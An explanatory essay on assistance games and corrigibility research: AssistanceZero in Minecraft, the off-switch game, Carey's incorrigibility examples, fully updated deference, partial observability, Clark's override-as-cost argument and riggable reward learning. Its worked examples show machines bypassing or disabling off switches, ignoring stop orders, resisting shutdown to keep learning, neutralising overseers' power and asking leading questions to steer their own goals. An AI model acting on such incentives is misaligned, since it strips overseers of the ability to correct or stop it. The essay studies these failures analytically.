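Before the break, each block in the fifth row had a 0.6 chance of being right. Placing one earned 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, so building the row was reasonable. After the break, breaking another block in that row earns 0.92 − 0.08 = 0.84 points on average. Putting the missing block back would lose 0.84, and breaking a block in the fourth row would lose 0.74. The assistant therefore clears the fifth row and stops.

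The calculation has no special rule for corrections. If the user had started the roof on top of the fifth row, the same formula would have raised the belief in five. Watching the row go up without objecting is evidence too, since someone who wanted four would probably have stepped in. Any action changes the belief if it is more likely under some goals than others, and the plan follows from the belief. (A command to stop is one more action to interpret, with difficulties of its own.)

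An assistant with a fixed blueprint for five rows assigns probability 1 to that height, and Bayes' rule keeps it at 1 whatever the user does. Replacing the broken block therefore always earns a point, so the assistant puts it back every time, just as Kubernetes restarts a deleted copy.

The example leaves out other reasons for breaking a block. If the user were cutting the first notch in a row of battlements, the assistant would remove blocks that should have stayed. How far the assistant generalizes from one broken block depends on which houses it considers likely.

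### Planning for more than 10^400 houses

In the real task, the assistant can't list every possible goal. The building area has 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, counting air. Laidlaw and colleagues put the number of possible goals at more than 10^400, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. There are also more than 20,000 possible actions, although most are invalid at any given moment. Fern and colleagues had already shown that assistance problems of this kind are PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists don't expect any efficient method to solve all of them exactly.

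AssistanceZero is an approximate method based on AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by searching through possible moves. In chess, the rules determine the position after each move. But a building assistant doesn't know what the user will do next or how many points a block will earn, because both depend on a blueprint it can't see. So Laidlaw and colleagues trained a neural network to predict both.

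The network takes the history of the game as input, including which player last changed each position, so the assistant never has to guess who broke a block. A coding agent often has to guess who made a change. The network has four outputs. The first two, which come from AlphaZero, suggest promising actions and estimate the future reward. The third gives the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house, which takes 11,000 numbers instead of a probability for every possible house. The fourth predicts the user's next action.

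To choose an action, the program searches ahead:

1. It picks a promising action for the assistant.
2. It draws a likely user action from the network's predictions.
3. It works out the resulting building, and estimates the points by averaging over the predicted block types.
4. It repeats this from the new position until it reaches one it hasn't examined, then adds the network's estimate of later rewards.

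After 100 such simulations in training, the program favours the actions it explored most, and the network learns to make similar choices without searching. The network learned this well enough that turning off the search after training made no measurable difference.

When the user breaks a block, this network recalculates the probabilities at every position rather than choosing among three stored wall heights. It trained on houses that people built and presumably learned that walls tend to be level, so the probabilities along the whole row can fall together. In a test with a simulated user, the full assistant built 25.2 per cent of the house, while a version without memory contributed nothing overall.

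### Training with simulated users

Training the assistant with users takes far more games than people could play, so Laidlaw and colleagues developed simulated users, using recordings of 18 sessions in which five people built houses. An experienced player helped in half of the sessions.

Simulated users that only maximized reward were poor substitutes for people. One finished 99 per cent of the house in ten minutes, while people finished 80 per cent, and its individual actions were unlike those of people. Simulated users that only imitated the recordings predicted individual actions well but finished 41 per cent in that time, probably because small errors accumulated. The best compromise used imitation to suggest actions and search to choose among them, and finished 75 per cent. Assistants trained with this kind of user generally did best when paired with the other simulated users, and those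 trained with users that only maximized reward did worst.

The table compares the assistants on houses they hadn't seen in training. The first three rows use a simulated user that only imitates, and the last four use one that also searches.

| Assistant | House completed (%) | User's actions | Built by assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 200 | – |
| Best standard reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 191 | 7.2 |
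| AssistanceZero | 79.8 | 158 | 27.0 |
| None | 90.0 | 245 | – |
| Imitates builders | 89.8 | 240 | 2.3 |
| Imitates builders, then an expert helper | 90.4 | 241 | 2.9 |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6 | 179 | 26.0 |

The standard method, PPO, learns from reward alone. Early in training, most of the blocks it places are wrong, so it learns to build almost nothing. The best version of PPO needed extra training signals, including a reward based only on the assistant's own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that using this reward no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the user from building.

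The comparison with imitation is less conclusive. The researchers based the imitating assistants' training on the first stages of training a chatbot or a code-completion tool, but only nine recorded sessions showed an expert helping. More examples might have narrowed the gap. The researchers left out reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual next stage for chatbots, because it was hard to apply to single steps such as moving left.

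### The test with sixteen people

Sixteen people then each built one house five times. The first build was for practice. They did the other four, in varying order, alone, with the better imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human helper. They didn't know which assistant they had.

With AssistanceZero, people placed and broke significantly fewer blocks than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human assistant. Participants remarked that it learned well from corrections. After they broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break several more.

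Those remarks and the illustrated case of the walls are the only evidence about corrections. Laidlaw and colleagues did not count how often the assistant understood a correction, or how often it removed blocks that should have stayed. The study shows that an assistant trained entirely with simulated users can help real users with a task where the blueprint is clear and mistakes take seconds to repair.

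### Slips and unfamiliar habits

As with a push on a robot arm, the inference depends on how likely the assistant thinks a slip is. In the invented example, a user who wanted five rows had a 0.01 probability of breaking that block. For a clumsier user, that probability might be 0.10. The assistant's belief that the user wants five rows would then fall only to 0.46, and breaking another block would earn 0.08 points on average, so the assistant would do better to wait or find out more.

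If the assistant keeps the figure of 0.01 and this user slips, it starts to demolish a correct wall. Suppose the user would put the block back with a probability of 0.20 if they wanted five rows and 0.01 otherwise. When they put it back, the assistant's belief that they want five rows recovers from 0.08 to 0.63, and it rebuilds. The slip damages only a few blocks in Minecraft, but the same mistake with databases would destroy data.

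Deliberate actions can also mislead the assistant. Someone might break a block to get into the house, intending to close the gap later. If the simulated users never did this, the assistant may infer that the user doesn't like the wall as built. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test accidental breaks or unusual habits separately. Their recordings include any slips the five people made, but 18 sessions are probably too few to show how slips vary from person to person.

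The assistant can also treat the user's biases as unknown. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) describes an assistant that advises a user whose reward function and biases are both hidden. Treating both as unknown makes the assistant less likely to mistake a bias for a preference, but each action then has more possible explanations, so the assistant needs more evidence to choose between them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, studies players who interact repeatedly. It presents learning algorithms with proven guarantees on how far the total reward falls short of that of the best joint strategy in hindsight.

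### Literal and instructive readings

Users may also choose their actions because they know the assistant is watching. A literal reading of a broken block is that the user wants it gone, while an instructive reading adds that the user chose that block for what it would tell the assistant. On the instructive reading, a user who wanted walls three blocks high would break a block in the fourth row, since that shows more clearly where the wall should end. If the assistant therefore lowers the probability of a fifth-row break at height three from 0.10 to 0.01, its belief in three after seeing such a break falls from 0.13 to about 0.01. It becomes more confident in four, which is a mistake if the user wanted three and started at the top.

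Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed why a person might act to teach a robot what they want. In their example, a person makes two items, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Making two staples is worth 1.02, and making one of each is worth 1.00. But if the robot sees two staples, it makes 90 more, worth 45.9, whereas if it sees one of each, it makes 50 of both, worth 50. By making one of each, the person loses 0.02 at first but gains 4.1 from what the robot makes. In a cooking task in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), waiting can be the best signal, because picking up an ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot.

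### Correcting a wrong guess in one move

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that a literal reading can leave a user unable to correct a robot in time. In their example, a person and a robot build a shape from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The shape is either low, with both remaining blocks at the side, or tall, with one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the last.

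Someone who wants the low shape has to place a block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape can place either block first, so a literal robot expects them to choose the side half the time. If the robot's belief in the low shape starts at b, then after a block at the side it is

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

With b = 0.2, this gives 0.33. The robot still expects the tall shape, so it puts the last block on top. If the person puts their own block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side, which also makes the tall shape. When b is below one third, the person can't get the low shape, no matter how rationally they act.

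The robot can resolve the ambiguity by treating the person's action as instructive. A person who wanted the tall shape would do slightly better to place their block on top, because this rules out the low shape and makes the robot less likely to respond wrongly. The robot therefore infers that a block at the side means the low shape, and it adds the other side block. This works from any starting belief that gives neither shape a probability of zero. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot corrigible because the person can always steer it to the right shape. The word more often describes a system with no incentive to prevent or resist correction.

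If both players are perfectly rational and the game meets two conditions, a single round of this reasoning provably does as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. Each goal must have at least one best signalling action that it shares with no other goal, and signalling must not reduce the person's reward.

Both conditions are hard to meet. The Minecraft game has about 20,000 actions and more than 10^400 goals, so most goals can't have an action of their own. The signal also depends on the person anticipating a literal robot that sometimes errs, and it can be very faint when errors are rare. In the example with b = 0.2, if that robot's choices are fairly noisy (β = 1), someone who wants the tall shape gains 0.44 points on average by placing their block on top. If the robot nearly always picks what it thinks best (β = 10), they gain only 0.003, which few people would notice.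 Lazarski and Fernández Fisac computed their results for the two shapes and did not test them with people.

The instructive reading also fails users who aren't trying to teach. Suppose one user in five wants the low shape, and the robot knows this. The following shares of users get the shape they want:

| | Literal robot | Instructive robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal users | 80% | 60% |
| Instructive users | 80% | 100% |

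The instructive robot gives literal users the wrong result whenever they want the tall shape and start at the side. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved more generally that in any game with a shared reward, a literal robot with an instructive user does at least as well as an instructive robot with a literal user. The proof assumes that the robot responds optimally to the user it expects, and that users who try to teach a literal robot do no worse than users who don't.

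Milli and Dragan also used recordings of 60 people moving through a grid where each of three tile colours could be safe or carry a penalty. Some of the people knew that a learner would watch them. Even from this group, the literal robot inferred the tile values slightly more accurately, though the difference could have been chance. The instructive model described 70 per cent of the group better than the literal model did, so a substantial minority who had a reason to teach apparently didn't behave as the instructive model predicted.

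Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that an instructive reading makes a robot more responsive to its user even when its model of the user is inaccurate. In the block example, the robot does respond to every placement, but when a literal user wants the tall shape, this leads it to build the wrong one. The robot could avoid the problem by telling users in advance what each placement will mean. Placing a block at the side would then be less like giving evidence about the goal and more like setting it directly, as turning the thermostat's dial does.

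## The off-switch game and when a confident system stops deferring

Pressing an off switch is a blunt correction because it conveys that something is wrong but not what. If the machine has found a way around the switch, the person may have nothing else to try. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine can't finish its task once it is off, so one with a fixed goal has a reason to get around the switch even if nobody gave it a wish to survive.

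*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) uses a simple model of this problem to examine whether a machine that is unsure what the human wants, like the assistant in the Minecraft assistance game, has a reason to leave its off switch working. The paper proves that it does if the human always makes the right decision. If the human sometimes errs, the answer depends on how confident the machine is.

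### Three options

The machine is considering an action whose value to the human is U, which may be positive or negative. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes U as a random draw that the human knows and the machine doesn't. The machine tries to maximize value for the human, and it moves first. It can

- act at once and bypass the switch, which is worth U;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
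- announce the action and wait while the human either allows it or presses the switch.

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U in the first case and 0 in the second, which is max(U, 0). This is never less than U and never less than 0, so its average can't be lower than the average of either:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

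The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. Waiting is strictly better whenever the machine gives some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits, the human allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

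The result holds only if the machine treats the press as evidence about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with a machine that treats the press as a random event. If an action is worth 8.5 on average and the machine expects a random shutdown one time in ten, waiting is worth only 0.9 × 8.5 = 7.65, so the machine does better to disable the switch. It then resists the person's intervention as a disturbance to its task.

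### How many mistakes the machine tolerates

Now raise the probability of +10 to 0.95. Acting is worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.95 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.05 × e × 20 = 9.5 − 10.5e.

This is more than 8.5 only if e is below 1/10.5, or about 9.5 per cent. The machine bypasses anyone who errs more often than that. The limit falls quickly as the machine becomes more confident:

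| Probability of +10 | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the human never errs | Highest error rate at which the machine waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

(Above the limit in the first row, the machine switches itself off instead of acting.)

Bayes' rule explains the limit. If the machine is 95 per cent confident that its action is good, a human who errs 15 per cent of the time will press the switch in 18.5 per cent of cases. The action is good and the press is a mistake in 14.25 per cent of all cases, and the action is bad and the press is correct in 4.25 per cent. A press therefore raises the probability of harm from 0.05 to 0.23. Stopping is worthwhile only if that probability exceeds one third, so the machine can calculate in advance that a press would not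 justify stopping.

In the last rows of the table, even a small loss from delay would also outweigh the benefit of waiting. At 0.999, waiting for a perfect human gains 0.02, so the machine would act at once if asking reduced its payoff by more than that.

People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by having the human allow an action of value U with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/τ)), where a larger τ means a more erratic human. At τ = 5, the human wrongly blocks the +10 action 12 per cent of the time but wrongly allows the −20 action less than 2 per cent of the time. If the machine is 0.95 confident that the action is good, acting alone is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 8.35, so it acts. At τ = 4, waiting is worth 8.77, so it waits.

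If the machine's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, waiting beats the best alternative by

σ² × (the human's average responsiveness) − |μ| × P(correction).

Responsiveness measures how fast the chance of permission rises as U rises. A correction is any case in which the human reverses what the machine would have done alone. The second term is what the machine would lose if corrections came at random. The first term can outweigh the second only if the machine is unsure about U and the human's choices depend on U.

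A machine is sometimes right to overrule a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the toddler switch it off. But the machine applies the same formula to adults, using its own estimates of how often they err and how reliable it is. If either estimate is wrong, it may ignore a competent operator's attempt to switch it off.

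Designers could try to prevent this by setting the machine's confidence lower than the evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this strengthened the incentive to wait but made the machine less useful, because it became worse at choosing which action to propose. Its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

### Obeying orders or inferring what they mean

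An off switch gives the human one decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) instead studies a human who gives a series of orders, each of which the machine can follow or ignore. The reward is a weighted sum of features, as for the robot arm, and only the human knows the weights θ. The paper measures the machine's obedience, which is how often it follows orders, and its autonomy advantage, which is how much more reward it earns than a machine that always obeys.

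Suppose someone orders coffee on four mornings out of five and tea on the fifth. If they always want coffee and sometimes misspeak, an obedient machine brings the right drink 80 per cent of the time, while a machine that has learned to bring coffee regardless is always right. If they instead want tea on hot days, and the learning machine has no feature for the weather, the obedient machine is always right and the learning machine is right 80 per cent of the time. The orders are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to determine which case is true.

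Milli and colleagues proved that a machine with a correct model of the human never does worse, on average, than an obedient one. The best such machine obeys every order only if the human never errs; otherwise, it eventually follows only the correct orders. Its long-run advantage over an obedient machine is larger when the human errs more, although it learns more slowly from such a human.

The simulations used ten possible actions and ten features, with weights and features drawn at random. The machine estimated the weights, θ, by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that made the human's past orders most probable. It earned more reward than an obedient machine, and it obeyed less as it learned.

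Milli and colleagues then gave the machine the wrong list of features. When the list included irrelevant features, the machine obeyed more than it would have with the right list and still earned more than an obedient machine. When features were missing, it obeyed less than it should have and could earn less than an obedient machine. They conclude that designers should err towards including too many features.

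A long list doesn't cover every order, though. In an example from the paper, three actions have the feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The third action is best if the sum of the two weights is positive, and the first is best if it is negative. No weights make the middle action the single best choice, so a machine that infers θ will never follow an order to take it. If the middle action is "do nothing", the machine ignores orders to stop.

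The maximum-likelihood machine follows its first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice, provided the limit on the size of the weights is high enough. Milli and colleagues used this property to detect missing features. The machine obeys its first ten orders and checks how many of them it would have followed if each had been the first. If the share is well below 1, its list of features is probably wrong, so it goes on obeying. In simulation, this check raised the reward when features were missing and didn't lower it in the long run when none were.

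The robot arm built by Bobu and colleagues uses a confidence estimate to detect a similar problem, but when it can't explain a push, it barely learns from it and returns to its path. The machine with the ten-order check instead follows orders it can't explain. Following them is the safer default for an off switch, since people are most likely to press it for a reason the machine has no feature for.

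### A wrong reward model

The guarantee that inference beats obedience requires a correct model. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what one programming error can do. (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name of the assistance game.)

In Carey's example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty machine calculates the value of the risky action as 2 or 54. Both are more than the safe action's 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human orders.

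Adding a shutdown option worth 0 doesn't help, because the faulty machine's formula values continuing at 2 or 54, depending on whether θ is 0 or 1. The machine therefore treats an order to shut down as a mistake and learns nothing from it about θ. In 5 per cent of games, the machine is faulty and θ is 1. Continuing then scores −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No game can score more than 2, so the average is negative however well the human plays.

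Carey then tests several repairs. If the machine is hard-wired to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action and stop any machine that disobeys. The outcome is worth 1 with a working machine and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty machine can reach the risky outcome by a route on which the switch doesn't work, it takes that route.

Designers could give the machine a large reward for shutting down, but then the working machines would shut down too and nobody would benefit. Or they could give it a reward equal to what it would have expected from continuing, which is called utility indifference. In Carey's version, this works if avoiding the switch leaves the machine slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings a small gain, for example because the machine can reuse the switch's parts.

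Russell would address errors of this kind by keeping the machine's uncertainty broad. In an exchange reported in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), he describes a machine that starts with a weak prior, meaning beliefs that rule out very little, and narrows them gradually, so it should never be completely certain of something false.

Broad uncertainty repairs Carey's example if it includes uncertainty about the sign. Suppose the faulty machine assigns a 5 per cent probability to the sign being wrong and expects people to order a shutdown by mistake one time in 200. A shutdown order is then about 200 times as likely if continuing is worth −50 as otherwise. The order raises the probability that continuing is worth −50 from 0.025 to 0.84. The expected value of continuing is then about −37, so the machine stops. Even a 1 per cent probability that the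 sign is wrong would be enough to make it stop.

The difficulty is that someone has to anticipate the error. The machine in the example was already as uncertain about θ as it should have been, but it had no doubts about the formula that connects θ to the reward. Carey argues that no machine can reason over every possible world and goal, so designers will rely on approximations, and each can contain a mistake that the machine's uncertainty doesn't cover.

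In Carey's last example, a faulty machine passes the ten-order check. The machine can't tell a better action from a worse one and records both under the same name. It predicts the human's orders perfectly, so it passes the check and starts to act on its own judgement, and from then on it always performs the worse action. If the better action was shutting down, it will never shut down again. Giving the machine more possible goals wouldn't help, because the fault lies in how it classifies actions. He therefore wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately from the rest of the system. This approach belongs with goals designed to accept updates.

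Six years later, *Human Control* (2023) still listed less rational humans and inaccurate priors as reasons a machine of this type may ignore instructions. It added that no known algorithm gave machines an incentive to accept corrections in all plausible toy examples.

### A machine that expects to learn the rest by itself

A machine that is still uncertain can have reason to resist shutdown if it expects to resolve the uncertainty later. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out this argument, which comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

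The machine considers three possible goals equally likely and starts to pursue the first. It then sees its programmers approaching the off switch and concludes that the first goal is wrong, which leaves the other two at 50 per cent each. Suppose, using invented numbers, that pursuing the right goal is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. The programmers know the right goal but are less capable, so they would achieve 7 by themselves.

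| What the machine does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Picks one of the two goals | 5 |
| Pursues both by half | 5 |
| Shuts down and leaves the work to people | 7 |
| Avoids shutdown, finds out which goal is right, then pursues it | 10, less the cost of finding out |

Without the last row, the machine accepts shutdown, and would even if people were much less capable than it is. Adding the last row makes it stay on unless the loss from finding out exceeds 3. It can start resisting before it finishes learning because it can already predict that it will learn.

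If one of the two remaining goals is the right one, resisting does no harm, since people end up with almost 10 instead of 7. The argument matters when the right goal was never among those the system considered. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. When people try to stop it, it asks which colour they like, and after that it has nothing more to learn from them.

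Arbital argues that designing a machine not to expect to learn would also remove its reason to defer. The machine shuts down because it believes that people's behaviour depends on the right goal, but if that is true, it can learn the goal by watching them. If no observation could show which goal is right, the machine averages over the goals that remain and pursues the average as though it were a fixed goal.

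One of Russell's replies to Yudkowsky is that a machine with a weak prior acts cautiously, asks permission and keeps observing for as long as it has more to learn. Yudkowsky answers that the machine stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. A weak prior does delay the problem, and a machine that stays cautious for years gives people more time to notice a mistake, but the weak prior doesn't give the machine a reason to accept the correction at the end of that time.

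Another reply is that "do nothing and keep observing" is also an action. Under the off-switch result, the machine should announce this action and wait for the human's decision, unless it is already certain what the human will decide. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell sees no problem with it, and if it isn't, the human can refuse.

Whether this works depends on how the machine explains a refusal. In the table, a perfectly rational human would let the machine stay on, because 10 is more than 7 under either goal. A refusal makes no sense under any goal the machine considers, so the machine can only treat it as a human error. The off-switch theorem covers humans who never err, whereas Arbital assumes only that they do fairly well. Russell's reply therefore holds if some goal on the machine's list would make the refusal sensible, but fails if people refuse because the right goal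 isn't on the list, which is when they most need the switch.

Russell also argues that a small error in the learned goal may not matter. If the machine rules out the true goal but its candidate goals include one that delivers 99.9 per cent of the same value, people are probably still far better off than they would be on their own. This makes the outcome less worrying, but it doesn't make the off-switch work. Yudkowsky expects the error to be enormous under any learning rule anyone can now state.

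According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement depends on whether the machine could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. The robot experiments offer some evidence that models often omit what a person cares about, since a model with a short list of features failed when someone wanted the cup kept away from their body. Russell's condition that the machine never rule out the true goal therefore looks hard to meet. But the errors in the experiments were modest, and Yudkowsky's claim that an uncorrectable error would destroy everything people value rests on the failure of past proposals rather than a proof.

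### What one side knows and the other doesn't

The original game assumes the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and show that a machine may have reason to bypass the switch even if it has the right goal and the human is perfectly rational.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only they know which. The machine has received code that works on only one of the versions, and only the machine knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code is worth:

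| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the machine always asks, the person decides without knowing which code the machine has. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so the person refuses, and +2 on average on version 2.0, so the person agrees. The overall average is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

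The machine can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. The person still agrees on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, the best the two can achieve without talking to each other. Bypassing the person helps because legacy code does little harm on version 2.0, and because the person would otherwise block it on version 1.0, where it works.

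If the machine knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't, it loses nothing by always deferring. If the human knows nothing relevant that the machine doesn't, it loses nothing by never deferring. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the machine defer less. Garber and colleagues show this with three equally likely versions and two kinds of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
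|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the machine to always ask, which is worth 1 on average. If the person sees the whole number, the best plan is for the machine to run code A without asking and to ask only about code B, which is worth 4/3. Seeing the whole number lets the person pick out the one combination worth −5, but this requires the machine to ask only when it has code B. Giving the machine less information can also make it defer less.

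One fix is for the machine to report what it knows. In the first example, if the machine showed the person the code, they would run it only when it matched the version, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever the machine can communicate everything it has observed, some optimal plan has it always defer. A partial report may not help, since they also construct games in which letting the machine send one more message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

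Full reports are realistic when a system is deciding whether to delete a file, but much less so when it has read a million documents. A summary would be a partial report, and the human would still need time to read it. Garber and colleagues also assume that asking has no downside, that the game lasts one step and that the human doesn't err. Dropping these assumptions would often give the machine more reasons not to wait.

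Unlike Carey's faulty machine, this one serves the person better by bypassing them. Broader uncertainty about the goal would not change its plan, since it already has full information about the goal. The danger is that the switch loses value as a safeguard, because a person who sees a machine run code without asking can't tell whether it had good private information or a plus sign where there should have been a minus.

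### A second source of the same information

In the original game, the machine can learn about U only from the human's decision, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is an important limitation. If the machine has another source, it may prefer to disable the switch, consult that source and decide by itself.

Take the first example again, with +10 at a probability of 0.6 and −20 at 0.4. If the human errs at a rate e, waiting is worth 6 − 14e. Suppose the machine can also run a test that reveals whether the action is good, with an error rate t and a cost c. Disabling the switch and following the test is worth 6 − 14t − c, so the machine prefers it whenever

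14(e − t) > c.

If the human errs 5 per cent of the time and the test errs 1 per cent of the time, the machine bypasses the human when running the test reduces its payoff by less than 0.56. It also gains little by running the test and then asking the human, because a favourable result raises its confidence to 0.993, and it would then defer only to a human who errs no more than 1.3 per cent of the time.

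Keeping the machine's uncertainty broad makes this failure worse, because a less certain machine gains more from whichever source is more accurate. At a starting confidence of 0.95, the 14 in the formula falls to 10.5. Giving the human the test result as well would help. If that brought the human's error rate down to 1 per cent, the machine would gain nothing by acting alone. But the human would have to understand the result, and the machine would have to believe that they did.

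### An override as a cost

In the off-switch game, a human override is valuable to the machine because it prevents mistakes. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that for most fixed goals, an override leaves the machine worse off. The argument concerns machines that hold their goal as "settled", meaning they expect to learn nothing from an override about what the goal should be or about errors in how they pursue it.

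Suppose such a machine expects to achieve 10 if left alone and estimates a 10 per cent chance that people will stop it first. Its expected achievement is 9. Halving that chance would raise this by 0.5, whether the machine's goal is to collect stamps or to cure a disease. It may still leave the switch alone if tampering would lower its expected achievement by more than 0.5 in other ways.

Clark makes an exception for goals that depend on the welfare of the people who hold the override, but considers it narrow. A machine that wants everyone to flourish has no reason to kill its overseers, but it may have reason to make sure they never use their power. Suppose 100 people out of a million hold the override, and the machine weighs everyone's welfare equally. Reducing those 100 people's welfare to nothing would lower the total by only 0.01 per cent. The machine would serve its goal better by doing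 so if escaping the override increased what it expects to achieve by more than that.

The direction of this result follows almost directly from the definition of a settled goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already proved that a machine certain of the human's preferences defers only to a perfectly rational human. Clark accepts that we can't predict what any machine will do from an incentive of unknown size, and that researchers dispute how many real systems have settled goals.

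Clark also accepts that a machine that is uncertain about its goal prefers to defer, provided that its uncertainty is well calibrated and the human is rational enough. The two papers therefore agree about both kinds of machine, and the open question is how long a machine stays uncertain. Carey's faulty machine had a settled reward formula from the start, while Arbital's foresaw that its goal would become settled. Clark considers the strongest condition for removing the incentive to be that the machine expects its own oversight to be worth keeping, because preventing a mistake is no less valuable when only a few people hold the override.

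## Systems that can influence the corrections they learn from

A machine that asks people questions can often influence their answers, unlike the machine in the off-switch game, which chooses whether to wait for the human's judgement but can't change what that judgement will be. Suppose a household robot asks what to do about a cluttered desk and adopts the answer as its goal. In this invented example, it scores 10 for tidying the desk if the answer is "tidy" and 4 for leaving the desk alone if the answer is "leave it". A neutral question gets each answer half the time, so its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. A leading question, such as "Shall I finally sort out this mess?", gets "tidy" 90 per cent of the time, so its expected score is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, which is 2.4 more than the neutral question.

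This robot does what the person says, but first it makes the convenient answer more likely. It therefore has no need to block goal updates, the problem that *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) aims to solve. The motive to influence the answer arises when a system learns its goal and pursues it at the same time. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses such systems.

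### Choosing which parent to ask

Their running example is a child who asks one parent what career to pursue and adopts the answer for good. The banker reward function, R_B, gives a reward of 10, and the doctor reward function, R_D, gives only 1, because a banker's rewards are easier to get. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by deciding which parent to ask.

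Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable, meaning that the agent's behaviour changes which goal it ends up with on average. In symbols, let h be the complete record of what the agent did and observed, and let π be its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. The learning process gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h). The average goal under a policy is then

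Σ_h P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h) · R.

The process is unriggable if, from any point in the record onwards, this average is the same for every policy. The child's and the robot's processes are both riggable because the average depends on the policy. For the child, it is R_B after asking the mother and R_D after asking the father. For the robot, it is 0.5·R_tidy + 0.5·R_leave with the neutral question and 0.9·R_tidy + 0.1·R_leave with the leading one.

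A stricter condition is that the process be uninfluenceable. Facts about the world then determine the goal, and the agent's actions only help it discover those facts. If μ stands for a possible world (here, what each parent would say), the condition is that some fixed set of probabilities P(R | μ) satisfies

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

The same child can have any of three kinds of learning process, depending on what the parents might say:

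| What the parents might say | Learning process | Effect of choosing a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", with equal probability | Uninfluenceable | None, since either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each "banker" or "doctor", independently and with equal probability | Unriggable but influenceable | None on average, but it decides the career if they disagree |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | It decides the career |

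In the second row, the goal cannot be a fixed fact if the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". In the same world, the child would become certain of R_B after asking the mother, but of R_D after asking the father.

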